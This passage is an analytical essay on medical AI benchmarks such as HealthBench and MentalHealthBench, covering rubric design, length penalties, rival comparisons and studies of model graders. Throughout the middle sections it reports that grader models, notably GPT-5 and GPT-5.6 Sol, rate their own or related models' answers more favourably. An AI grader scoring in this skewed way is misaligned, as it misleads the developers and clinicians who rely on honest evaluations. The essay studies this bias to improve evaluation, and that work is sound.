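Shah and colleagues come closer to testing this, because two clinicians independently wrote a rubric for each of their 823 cases. A model then scored ten notes per case with both rubrics. In the later experiments, the two rankings agreed modestly, with a Kendall's tau between 0.38 and 0.43. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and a value of 0.4 means that the two rubrics put about 70 per cent of the pairs of notes in the same order, ignoring ties. The agreement was modest partly because the median note by then scored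 about 95 per cent, which left little difference between notes to rank.

Who writes a rubric can matter quite a lot for a single case, but most of the effect should cancel out over a whole benchmark. Suppose that having a different physician write the rubric for a case typically changes model A's lead over model B on that case by 30 points, and is equally likely to favor either model. The average lead would then typically change by about 1.3 points over 525 cases, the size of HealthBench Professional, and by about 0.4 points over 5,000 cases. A 1.3-point change is still enough to reverse a one-point lead like the one GPT-5.4 had over Claude Opus 4.7 on HealthBench Professional at launch.

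The effect of an instruction given to every physician does not cancel out in this way. If it moves the lead by three points in the same direction in every case, the average also moves by three points, however many cases there are. This arithmetic makes it plausible that the choice of behaviours matters more than the choice of doctors, but that is an inference, because no published experiment has given two groups of physicians different instructions for the same HealthBench cases.

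The people who write the criteria can decide which of two reasonable replies scores higher. In an invented example, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child and doesn't mention the child's weight. A short reply asks for the weight and lists the signs that need urgent care. A long reply gives the dose per kilogram, the daily maximum and the same warning signs, but asks no questions.

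| Criterion | Points if asking matters most | Points if completeness matters most | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the child's weight | +10 | +3 | met | not met |
| Gives the dose per kilogram | +4 | +8 | not met | met |
| States the maximum for one day | +3 | +6 | not met | met |
| Lists signs that need urgent care | +5 | +5 | met | met |

The short reply scores 0.68 against the other reply's 0.55 with the first set of points, and 0.36 against 0.86 with the second. Every criterion is medically sound in both sets, and a sensible doctor could defend either. If a developer tells its physicians to reward models that ask for missing information, it will get more rubrics of the first kind, and its model will score higher if it has learned to ask. An honest developer might well tell both the physicians and the team that trains the model to favor asking, because it believes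 that asking is good practice.

### Expert opinion and clinical guidelines

Some critics want individual doctors to make fewer of these decisions. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of stronger clinical evidence, and that its criteria may build in regional habits and personal quirks. They are especially concerned about low- and middle-income countries, where local guidelines can differ from what a criterion's writer assumes and where neglected tropical diseases matter more than their thin coverage in HealthBench suggests. They propose linking each criterion to a dated version of a clinical guideline, giving more weight to criteria with better evidence, and allowing the guideline to be overridden where the context calls for it.

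*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that fails a reply for a catastrophic error, does something similar. Its team, from the Chinese company Ant Group and a Beijing hospital, calls hand-written rubrics subjective and hard to scale. Their software generates questions from an American guideline on the most common type of lung cancer. It then searches the guideline and related literature, writes criteria with citations, and labels each criterion as something a reply must have, something it should have, or something that would be nice to have. The first release has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

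A reader can trace each of those criteria to a passage in the guideline, which is an advantage over a doctor's unexplained judgment. But the builder still chooses the guideline, defines the three tiers and picks the model that writes the criteria. An American guideline would also be of little use to the clinics that Mutisya and colleagues have in mind.

The main reply to the guideline proposal is that guidelines leave out much of what makes a good answer. A headache guideline can list the symptoms that call for a scan, but not how a chatbot should respond to someone who refuses to describe any symptoms. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) criticise expert opinion as a standard for treatment decisions, but accept that people have to judge qualities such as empathy. In HealthBench, 28 per cent of the criteria concern context awareness, communication or following instructions. Borgohain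 and Mariathas used language models to classify the consensus criteria. The models labelled about 70 per cent as normative rather than factual or procedural, although agreement between the models was only moderate.

On medical facts, criteria written by physicians may differ little from criteria taken from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86 per cent of the HealthBench Professional criteria on clinical facts or decisions rested directly on a passage in a guideline or similar document, so the physicians had evidently been using guidelines. Large studies of ordinary practice find that doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60 per cent of the time. The two percentages measure different things, but Kaul and Khurshid suspect that experts asked to grade an answer rely on official documents and leave out some of what they know from treating patients.

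They regard this as a fault, because guidelines simplify and go out of date. One of their examples is a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure. She was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can make the ankles swell, and furosemide, a diuretic, for the swelling. The furosemide worsened her low potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and treated her successfully. OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors, recommended more furosemide in what it called a guideline-directed answer. ChatGPT for Clinicians also failed to spot that the diltiazem was causing the swelling that the furosemide was treating. A rubric taken straight from a heart failure guideline could easily give points for the wrong furosemide dose.

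This is a serious objection to using a benchmark score as a measure of good treatment. It is a weaker reason to suspect that the benchmark favours its builder, since every large model has been trained on the same guidelines and would gain from reciting them. A developer's preferences can have more influence on criteria that no guideline covers, such as how many questions a model should ask or how firmly it should state a conclusion.

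### Why completeness rewards length

How much a reply should include is another matter of taste, and completeness is the largest category in HealthBench, with 39 per cent of the criteria. A model doesn't see the criteria when it answers, but it can meet more of them by mentioning more things. Suppose one extra sentence has a 20 per cent chance of meeting a 5-point criterion and a 2 per cent chance of incurring an 8-point penalty. On average it gains 0.84 of a point, which adds nearly four points on the 100-point scale in a case with 22 positive points. Adding more such sentences keeps raising the model's expected score until it runs out of relevant things to say.

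Models lose most of their points by leaving things out. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a healthcare model developed from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 itself scored 50 on HealthBench Professional and 22 on HealthBench Hard, and most of its failures came from leaving out content, with penalties far behind. The results on GAPS fit this pattern. On its factual and explanatory questions, GPT-5 met more than 80 per cent of the must-have criteria, while every model did poorly on the nice-to-have ones. A test that gives points for all of these criteria leaves models the most room to improve on the least important ones.

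Longer replies are often better, and a doctor who asks about drug interactions may want all of them. But a clinician between two appointments may miss the one important warning in a page of text, and a rubric that checks only whether the warning is included would give that page the same credit as a short reply where the warning is easy to find.

HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts for length. *MDIA*, the paper on a diagnostic system from the company TietAI, gives the rate as 0.0000294 per character beyond 2,000 characters, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 100-point scale, for a reply of *L* characters, that is

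$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - 0.00294\,(L - 2000)$$

or 1.47 points for every 500 characters. Two thousand characters are roughly 300 words of English. If two models both have a raw score of 70 but one averages 2,800 characters and the other 4,300, their adjusted scores are 67.6 and 63.2. A difference of 340 characters, about one short paragraph, is worth a full point.

Both *MDIA* and OpenMFM's review describe the length adjustment as a penalty on replies above the threshold. On the original HealthBench, shorter replies can apparently also earn a bonus. LLMReference, a site that tracks benchmark scores, lists a preview of GPT-5.6 with a raw score of 55.6 and an average reply length of 1,764 characters. The length-adjusted scores on its list are all between 55.8 and 57.0, so if the site copied the figures correctly, the adjustment must have raised this model's score.

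OpenAI appears to have derived the penalty rate from its own models. According to the review of *HealthBench Professional*, moving from the low to the medium verbosity setting adds about 1,300 characters to a reply and 3.9 points to the unadjusted score, which the 3.8-point penalty for that length almost exactly cancels. This is a sensible way to stop developers from raising a score just by turning up the verbosity, but it ties the penalty to how much OpenAI's models gain from writing more. A rival model that gains three points per 1,300 extra characters loses by being verbose, while one that gains five still benefits. This is arguably fair, since text that meets fewer criteria is less useful, but the criteria also reflect the builder's choices. Outside evaluators adopt both the criteria and the rate. *InclusionMed*, for example, reports the length-adjusted score and follows OpenAI's procedure.

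The length penalty applies at the same rate to every kind of task. About a quarter of HealthBench Professional consists of writing and documentation, where the right length varies by document. A thorough discharge letter may need far more than 2,000 characters, but the penalty is the same as for a rambling answer to a simple question. The penalty lowers every model's score, especially for models that write long documents when the task calls for them.

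TietAI's experience shows how strongly the length adjustment can shape a system. The company told its system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut preambles and filler but never doses, time windows or warning signs. The average reply shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. The shorter replies should have saved about 4.7 points in penalties, so the score before penalties must have fallen by roughly 3.6 points. This means the system was meeting fewer of the physicians' criteria than before.

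That may still be an improvement for a busy reader, depending on how much brevity is worth. The formula sets that value with the same number, 0.00294, for all 525 cases, without reference to any physician's rubric. TietAI could therefore also gain on its rivals by learning the rule, and companies that train a model on rubric scores can do the same on a much larger scale.

### Physicians who shape both the product and the test

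A developer's idea of a good answer can also influence the criteria through the physicians who write them. In HealthBench Professional, by design, the physicians who wrote the rubrics had also held the conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, the product that then scored highest.

A doctor who has used one assistant for months may come to see its habits as features of a good answer. If it usually opens with a direct recommendation, a criterion such as "states the recommendation first" may seem like common sense, though a doctor used to Claude or Gemini might not think of it. Familiarity can also lower that assistant's score. The physicians who were trying to make ChatGPT fail got to know its weaknesses, and their criteria may penalise faults that other models don't have. The criteria may also miss faults that only other models have. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

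The same question arises with ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for the public, if physicians who wrote criteria for HealthBench also advised on the product. Their advice would push the product towards the answers they prefer, and their criteria would then reward those answers. The released verdicts identify physicians only by anonymous numbers, so readers cannot tell from them how many people did both. Even if nobody did, OpenAI would have briefed both groups and could have passed the same preferences to each.

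If physicians know what a good answer looks like, a developer should build their advice into the product, and a good test should then give it a high score. But where competent doctors differ, a preference shared by the product and the test makes the product look better than a model that follows an equally good convention. The other model loses points even though no individual criterion looks unfair.

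HealthBench's criteria are labeled by type, so anyone with the graded replies could roughly check whether they reward the style of OpenAI's models by calculating OpenAI's lead separately for accuracy and for communication and context awareness. A shared style should have little effect on whether a drug dose is correct and more on how a reply presents it. A lead that came mostly from communication and context awareness would therefore be a reason for suspicion, though not proof, since OpenAI's models might simply communicate better. A similar lead on accuracy would be harder to attribute to style.

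## What happens when the developer's own model does the grading

A grader has to check every reply in a benchmark against the benchmark's criteria. Testing one model on HealthBench takes about 50,000 of these checks, far more than physicians could do every time a company releases a model. OpenAI uses its own models as graders, most recently GPT-5.6 Sol for MentalHealthBench. Other builders, including Alibaba, also use OpenAI's models, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found them to be the most common graders in medical benchmarking. A bias in these models would therefore affect many tests that OpenAI did not build.

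A grader can wrongly raise a reply's score (a false credit) or wrongly lower it (a false denial). A false credit occurs when the grader marks a missing item as present or overlooks a fault that should lower the score.

### What agreement with physicians can show

Grader validation compares the model grader's verdicts with those of human experts on the same replies. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.1, the HealthBench grader, and reported a macro F1 of 0.709. For "met" verdicts, F1 is

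$$F_1 = \frac{2\,c}{2\,c + a + b}$$

where *c* is the number of criteria that both the grader and the physician mark as met, *a* the number that only the grader marks as met, and *b* the number that only the physician does. Macro F1 is the average of this figure and the equivalent one for "not met" verdicts, so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common answer. Perfect agreement gives 1, and tossing a coin gives about 0.5.

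A score of 0.709 is better than it looks, because physicians often disagree with each other. Pombal and colleagues tested graders from five developers on the same validation set. On a similar measure, the graders scored between 0.61 and 0.68, with GPT-5 at 0.64. On this evidence, GPT-4.1 was a reasonable choice of grader, and there is no sign that a competitor's model would have agreed with physicians much better.

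But average agreement doesn't show whether the grader treats every model equally. In an invented example, physicians and a grader each check 1,000 equally weighted criteria for two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, according to physicians | 500 | 500 |
| False credits | 80 | 20 |
| False denials | 20 | 80 |
| Criteria met, according to the grader | 560 | 440 |
| Agreement with physicians | 90% | 90% |

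The models are equally good, but the grader scores A 12 points higher. The macro F1 is 0.90 both overall and for each model, so breaking it down by model would not reveal the problem. A validation has to report false credits and false denials separately for each model to show whether the grader favours one of them.

OpenAI validated its grader against physicians' verdicts on only the 34 consensus criteria, while most of HealthBench's criteria each apply to just one conversation. A grader could be accurate on "tells the user to seek emergency care" and still be inaccurate on a criterion about the dose of an unusual drug.

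### Graders tested against answers a computer can check

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves, or higher than other graders rate it. It is hard to measure because a good model's high ratings of its own replies may be accurate. Pombal and colleagues began with tasks where a computer program can determine the right verdict.

They used twelve models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model produced replies, and every model then graded all twelve sets. For a grader *J* and a model *G*, the overestimation rate *O(J, G)* is the share of *G*'s failures that *J* marks as passes. The self-preference ratio compares a grader's rate for its own replies with its average rate for the *n* models outside its family:

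$$R(J) = \frac{O(J, J)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{G} O(J, G)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the grader overlooks its own failures as often as it overlooks those of unrelated models. Leniency alone doesn't produce a high ratio, since it raises both the numerator and the denominator.

The IFEval test has 541 prompts with simple instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 missed failures out of 32, which is far too few to support a conclusion.

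The results were much more striking on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. GPT-5 judged whether programs would pass 5,685 checks and was right 97 per cent of the time. But it wrongly predicted a pass on 128 of the 337 checks that its own programs failed, or 38 per cent. That was about 20 times its average rate for unrelated models' programs, which was 1.9 per cent.

This is partly because GPT-5's programs were the best of the twelve, so their remaining errors were subtle and harder for any grader to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked only at checks that both GPT-5 and one comparable rival had failed. The ratio fell but was still large, at between 5 and 12 depending on the rival.

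A likely cause is that the same misunderstanding affects both the model's answer and its grading. A model that misreads a problem writes the wrong program, then misreads the problem again when grading and finds no error. This can happen even if the model doesn't favor its own work. In medicine, a model that has learned an outdated dose might recommend it and then accept it when grading. HealthBench limits this risk by giving the grader a physician's criterion, but only where the criterion states the correct dose.

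### Twelve graders on HealthBench

HealthBench has no program that can establish the right verdict, so Pombal and colleagues compared each grader with the majority vote of five models, one from each family. They also calculated how many points each grader added to or took from each model's score, after subtracting the grader's average leniency.

| Grader | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Points given to itself |
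|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.0% | 31.1% | 0.80 | +2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −0.2 |

The Llama models and Claude Sonnet show no self-preference when measured by the ratio, but Claude Sonnet and Llama Scout give themselves a small bonus when measured in points. Claude Sonnet also gave GPT-5 a bonus of 1.9 points, slightly more than it gave itself, so using Claude Sonnet as the grader would not have hurt OpenAI. Gemma 4B is a small model that accepts about half of all failures, which makes it a poor grader of any model's replies. Its 11-point bonus is therefore weak evidence about the large models that developers use for grading.

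The GPT-5 row is the most relevant to OpenAI's benchmarks, but the ratio is misleading about where GPT-5's bonus comes from. GPT-5 gave itself 998 false credits and gave each unrelated model 1,075 on average, because those models had more failures to overlook. False credits therefore can't explain a bonus of four to five points, unless those GPT-5 gave itself carried unusually many points. Most of the bonus presumably comes from false denials, which the ratio doesn't count and which GPT-5 apparently made less often when grading its own replies. GPT-5 was a strict grader overall. It disagreed with the majority on 14 per cent of verdicts, and fewer than a fifth of those disagreements were false credits.

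A lenient grader changes the gap between two models only by the difference in how many points it adds to each. GPT-5 as grader gave itself 4.6 points more than the majority did and gave Claude Sonnet 2.0 points more, so it widened its own lead over Claude Sonnet by 2.6 points.

Pombal and colleagues also examined which criteria are most prone to self-preference. Penalties were slightly more prone to it than positive criteria, but the topic of the conversation mattered more. Grading its own reply raised a model's odds of overestimating it, and this effect was about twice as large in conversations about emergency referral as in those without a theme label (plausible range 1.2 to 3.9 times). They found no such difference between accuracy and communication criteria. This is weak evidence against the idea that self-preference is mostly about style, since a bias toward similar style should affect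 communication criteria more.

None of the twelve graders was GPT-4.1, the one HealthBench uses. *HealthBench-Psych* tests GPT-4.1 as a grader in mental health, alongside Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three graded the same replies from 20 models. They differed in strictness, with Gemini scoring replies about 12 points higher than Claude, but they ranked the models almost identically. Any two graders ordered only five to seven of the 190 pairs of models differently. After correction for strictness, none measurably favored its own replies.

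When GPT-4.1 was the only grader, it was about as strict with itself as with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6. It scored itself 2.9 points below its average from all three graders, and it scored Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.8 points and Kimi K2.6 2.7 points below their own averages. It also ranked Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot developed, above every OpenAI model.

This is good evidence that the original HealthBench grader was fairly even-handed, at least on mental health, but it doesn't show that the newer graders are. In Pombal and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku also showed little self-preference, but GPT-5 did show it. The bias therefore varies from model to model, and each new grader needs its own test. None of these experiments tested GPT-5.4, which grades HealthBench Professional, as a grader.

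### The trouble with a majority as the reference

A majority of models is a poor substitute for the truth, and it can distort the results in either direction.

A majority vote hides a grader's self-preference if models from the same developer are among the voters. When Pombal and colleagues removed OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B from the five voters, GPT-5's self-preference ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26. Models from different companies also make the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. On the checks that all twelve programs failed, every pass was an error, yet the five largest graders agreed on which ones to pass more often than chance would predict.

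The majority vote can also make an accurate grader look biased. Suppose GPT-5's reply describes a rare drug interaction in technical language, and the criterion requires a warning about it. GPT-5 recognises the warning, but three of the five voters don't. The experiment then counts GPT-5's correct verdict as a false credit. This problem is probably worst for the most capable model, which is most likely to be right when the others are wrong. GPT-5's ratio was still 1.38 when Pombal and colleagues compared it only with models of similar quality, but the same five models' votes also determined what counted as an error in that comparison.

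Only physicians could tell these possibilities apart. Until they do, 1.54 measures how differently GPT-5 and the other models grade GPT-5's replies, and both sets of grades could be partly wrong.

### Eight models rank each other's answers

Ansari and colleagues tested newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, on 620 questions that American physicians had asked on OpenEvidence. Each model then graded all eight answers to every question, including its own. It received the answers side by side in random order, without the models' names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness, then ranked the answers from best to worst.

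The eight models also acted as doctors in 200 simulated consultations based on published teaching cases, with a Mistral model playing the patient. They graded these consultations at four lengths. Including some smaller checks, the study contains 13,760 judgments.

Its main measure, Answer Rank Bias, holds the answer fixed and changes only the grader. If grader *k* gives model *j*'s answer to question *q* the rank *r*, with 1 as the best, the bias of model *j* on that question is

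$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

The bias is the average rank from the seven other graders minus the rank from the model that wrote the answer. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and its own model ranks it second, the bias is +3. Writing good answers doesn't in itself raise a model's bias, because the other graders rank the same answers.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias.

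| Grader | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The average bias was smaller in the consultations, between +0.53 and +0.62 positions depending on length. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias averaged +0.89. The same grader can therefore be much more biased on one task than on another.

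Hiding the models' names did almost nothing to prevent this bias. On 200 questions that the graders judged both ways, the bias was +1.24 with the names hidden and +1.15 with them shown. Removing the five marking criteria didn't reduce it either. Ansari and colleagues suspect that graders respond to a familiar style, format or way of reasoning, which remains in the answers when the names are hidden.

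Like Pombal and colleagues, they compared graders with other models. They published before a physician review was finished, so it is unclear whether doctors would rank GPT-5.6 Sol's answers closer to where Sol ranked them or to where the other seven models did. Each model also answered each question only once.

### Why ranks and scores disagree

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other graders did, but scored them 0.75 of a point lower. The lower scores may only mean that Terra grades every model's answers strictly. In an invented example, the other graders give Terra's answer 4.3 and the competing answers 4.2, while Terra gives its own answer 3.6 and the competing answers 3.0. Terra's score bias is −0.7, even though it ranks its own answer first and widens its lead from 0.1 to 0.6.

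If Terra graded a whole benchmark, its strictness would affect every model equally, so only the extra 0.5 would affect the ranking. The raw score bias is therefore a poor guide to which models gain on a leaderboard unless researchers correct it for strictness, as Pombal and colleagues and the *HealthBench-Psych* team did.

Ranks aren't affected by how strict a grader is, but they exaggerate small differences in marks. Five of the eight models had average total marks between 20.4 and 21.7 out of 25. When marks are this close, one extra point can move an answer up several places, so GPT-5.6 Sol's bias of almost three positions could correspond to a modest difference in marks.

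In HealthBench and MentalHealthBench, the grader checks one reply against one criterion at a time and doesn't rank replies. A score corrected for strictness is closer to this than a rank is, and the points Pombal and colleagues calculated are closer still, since they come from HealthBench's own criteria. Their results on IFEval also suggest that the grading method matters, because self-preference was far stronger when a grader compared two replies directly than when it checked them against criteria. The rank results show that GPT-5.6 Sol judges its own medical answers very differently than other models do, but not how many points this would change on a rubric.

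### Family preference and preference leakage

A developer usually grades its newest model with one of its older models. Family preference, the tendency to favour other models from the same developer, therefore matters more in practice than self-preference, but the evidence on it is less clear.

Ansari and colleagues found that graders placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than graders from other families did. They caution that this average includes each model's verdict on its own answer, so it doesn't isolate preference for the other model in the family. That preference can be roughly estimated using the average for self-preference, which was 1.22 positions. Each family has two graders and two answers, so models grade themselves in two of the four combinations. If models favoured only their own answers, the family average would be about 0.6, half of 1.22. An average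 of 1.27 implies that graders favoured the other model's answers by about 1.32 positions, assuming that all four combinations count equally. On these questions, preference for the other model in the family was probably about as strong as self-preference.

Results on HealthBench are mixed. GPT-5 marked GPT-oss-120B's failures as passes 37 per cent more often than those of unrelated models, which suggests a bias towards its own model family. But after correction for strictness, it scored GPT-oss-120B 1.5 points lower than the majority did, so its grading put the smaller OpenAI model at a disadvantage overall.

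A grader can also favour a model from another company. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li and colleagues found that graders favour models trained on data the graders had generated. If a start-up trains a medical model on thousands of answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the new model will pick up some of Sol's habits, and Sol may then grade it generously.

Preference leakage could raise the scores of OpenAI's rivals if they trained on ChatGPT's output, and of OpenAI's own new models if older ones produced part of their training data. Outsiders can rarely check whether either happened, because companies seldom describe the sources of their training data in detail. Preference leakage also means that a grader from a different company isn't necessarily independent.

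### MentalHealthBench

MentalHealthBench is a good test of how widely these findings apply, because its grader is GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the largest rank bias in Ansari and colleagues' study. OpenAI published the benchmark on 23 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it, and it is meant to cover the whole range of mental health conversations because earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. Three weeks before OpenAI published the benchmark, Transluce, an independent evaluator, released results from its own simulated conversations with users in crisis.

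The benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations and 5,262 criteria. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that just over half of the conversations are not acute, 18 per cent are severe and 28 per cent are emergencies. Two experts independently wrote criteria for each conversation and a third reviewed them. OpenAI generated four replies from each model for each conversation. The company has already included the benchmark in its safety reporting, with a section in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October.

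On MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.4. The 4.9-point gap is probably too large to be chance, because MentalHealthBench has twice as many conversations as HealthBench-Psych, where the margin of error was about two points either way. But MentalHealthBench has only about four criteria per conversation, less than half as many as HealthBench. If all criteria had equal weight, a net difference of about 260 verdicts out of 5,262 would account for the whole gap.

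It is tempting to take GPT-5's bonus of 4.6 points for itself, subtract it from 4.9 and conclude that the models are level. The same experiment supports quite different corrections, depending on which figures one carries over:

| Assumption about GPT-5.6 Sol as grader | Astra's corrected lead |
|---|---|
| Favours Astra as GPT-5 favoured itself, and is neutral towards Opus 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Favours Astra as GPT-5 favoured itself, and scores Opus 5.5 as GPT-5 scored Claude Sonnet | 2.3 |
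| Scores Astra as GPT-5 scored GPT-oss-120B, and Opus 5.5 as GPT-5 scored Claude Sonnet | 8.4 |

None of these is a good estimate. The last row has the right relationship, since Sol is grading Astra, a relative, and not itself. But GPT-oss-120B is a smaller, openly released model and may resemble GPT-5 much less than Astra resembles Sol. The grader, the criteria and the kind of conversation also differ. Ansari and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but their results are in positions, and nobody knows how many points on MentalHealthBench one position is worth.

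A direct test would be fairly simple. Someone would take the same replies from Astra and Opus 5.5 and have other models grade them with the same criteria and the same instructions. Each grader would have to give 42,096 verdicts, which is 5,262 criteria times four replies times two models. For each grader *J*, the figure of interest is Astra's lead:

$$L_J = S_J(\text{Astra}) - S_J(\text{Opus 5.5})$$

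where *S* is the benchmark score. A grader's general strictness mostly cancels out of this difference. If graders from Google, Moonshot and Mistral, companies that made neither model, also put Astra about five points ahead, family preference explains little of the lead. If they put it one point ahead, Sol's grading explains most of it. A Claude grader would be useful too, because its bias, if it has one, should favour Opus 5.5. A lead for Astra that survived grading by Claude would be convincing.

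The test could use new replies if OpenAI's originals were unavailable, as long as every grader saw the same ones. It can't show whether the criteria themselves favour Astra, because every grader would apply them.

### Panels, discarded criteria and human checks

The most common remedy is a panel of graders from several developers. Averaging three graders' scores shrinks a 4.6-point bonus from one of them to 1.5 points. In a majority vote, one grader's bias matters only where the other graders split. On LiveCodeBench, a vote of five graders reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from about 20 to 4.2. The ratio didn't reach 1, probably in part because graders share errors. On IFEval, the improvements were too small to be certain.

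The grading panel in *HealthBench-Psych* did not visibly disadvantage companies that had no model on it. Moonshot had none, and its Kimi K2.6 scored highest, though its lead was within the margin of error. The main drawback of a panel is cost, which roughly triples with three graders but remains far below the cost of having physicians grade everything.

Pombal and colleagues also found on IFEval that self-preference fell when they dropped criteria on which the graders often disagreed. This is easy to do, but it is riskier in medicine than in a test of instructions such as avoiding commas. If model graders, like physicians, disagree most about criteria on asking for missing information, dropping those criteria would remove much of what distinguishes a careful reply from one that is only complete. It would also keep every criterion on which all the graders make the same mistake. Sending the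 disputed criteria to physicians would be better than deleting them.

Human checks are the only remedy that doesn't depend on other models. To compare two models, physicians would review a random sample of the grader's verdicts without knowing which model wrote each reply, and count false credits and false denials separately for each model. This takes more work than an ordinary validation. If the grader is wrong on 10 per cent of verdicts, physicians would need to review about 1,900 verdicts per model to measure the difference in net errors to within two percentage points. Because physicians often disagree, two or three of them would have to review each verdict. The total would still be much smaller than the 60,896 physician verdicts that OpenAI has already collected for HealthBench.

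## How rival models and physicians are compared

A benchmark's test cases, criteria and grader can all be sound and its results can still give a false picture of who is ahead, because the developer also decides which systems to test and how to set them up. OpenAI's launch of HealthBench Professional in April 2026 shows how much this matters. The Decoder reproduced the company's chart of overall scores:

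| Tested | Score | Points behind the top score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | 10.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 15.2 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | 15.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | 22.9 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians is a product built around GPT-5.4, while the other AI entries are models. The product scored 59, 12 points more than the best rival model, Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 47. GPT-5.4 on its own led Claude by only 1.1 points, so the other 10.9 come from whatever the product adds. To its credit, OpenAI labelled the product clearly and published GPT-5.4's own score, without which readers could not have separated the model's lead from the product's.

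### What the product adds

ChatGPT for Clinicians can search millions of peer-reviewed sources, run longer literature reviews, and use "skills", which are reusable templates for jobs such as referral letters. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* said that the product also has its own citation tools and limits web search to trusted sources, such as the US drug regulator and medical societies. Neither article specifies which of these features were active during the test.

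The scores for different types of task don't fit the obvious explanation for the product's lead, which is literature search. The table uses figures from OpenMFM's review of *HealthBench Professional*, which gives only an approximate score for GPT-5.4 on care questions. The last column multiplies the product's lead over GPT-5.4 by each task's share of the 525 cases.

| Type of task | Cases | Product | GPT-5.4 | Physicians | Points added to the product's overall lead |
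|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care questions | 256 | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 | about 0 |
| Writing and documentation | 142 | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 | 8.0 |
| Medical research | 78 | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 | 1.3 |

The remaining 49 cases account for the other 1.6 points. Nearly three quarters of the product's lead over its own model comes from writing and documentation, where a search of medical journals should help least. On diagnosis and treatment questions, which make up half the benchmark, the product seems to have scored no higher than the model.

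It is unclear why the product did so much better at documents. The length penalty is unlikely to be the main reason, since GPT-5.4's documents would have had to be about 10,000 characters longer than the product's to lose 29.5 points from it. The product may have templates or hidden instructions for clinical documents, and the criteria may reward the same conventions. Running Claude Opus 4.7 with any such instructions would show how much of the lead another good model could gain by using them.

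Extra instructions can have an effect of this size. *M4Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with electronic health records, compared models with and without an added skill on 28 tasks. Claude Opus gained 8 points on a 100-point scale and Claude Sonnet gained 16. On a smaller set of eight tasks, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model gained less than one point. Because a skill that greatly helps one model may not help another, adding 10.9 points to 47.0 would not reliably estimate Claude's score inside a clinical product.

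Clinical products don't always beat general models either. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested two clinical products on 500 HealthBench items. OpenEvidence scored 62.6 and UpToDate Expert AI scored 61.3, while Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest-scoring of three general models, scored 77. The companies don't disclose which models their products run on, so the lower scores could be due to unhelpful tools or weaker underlying models.

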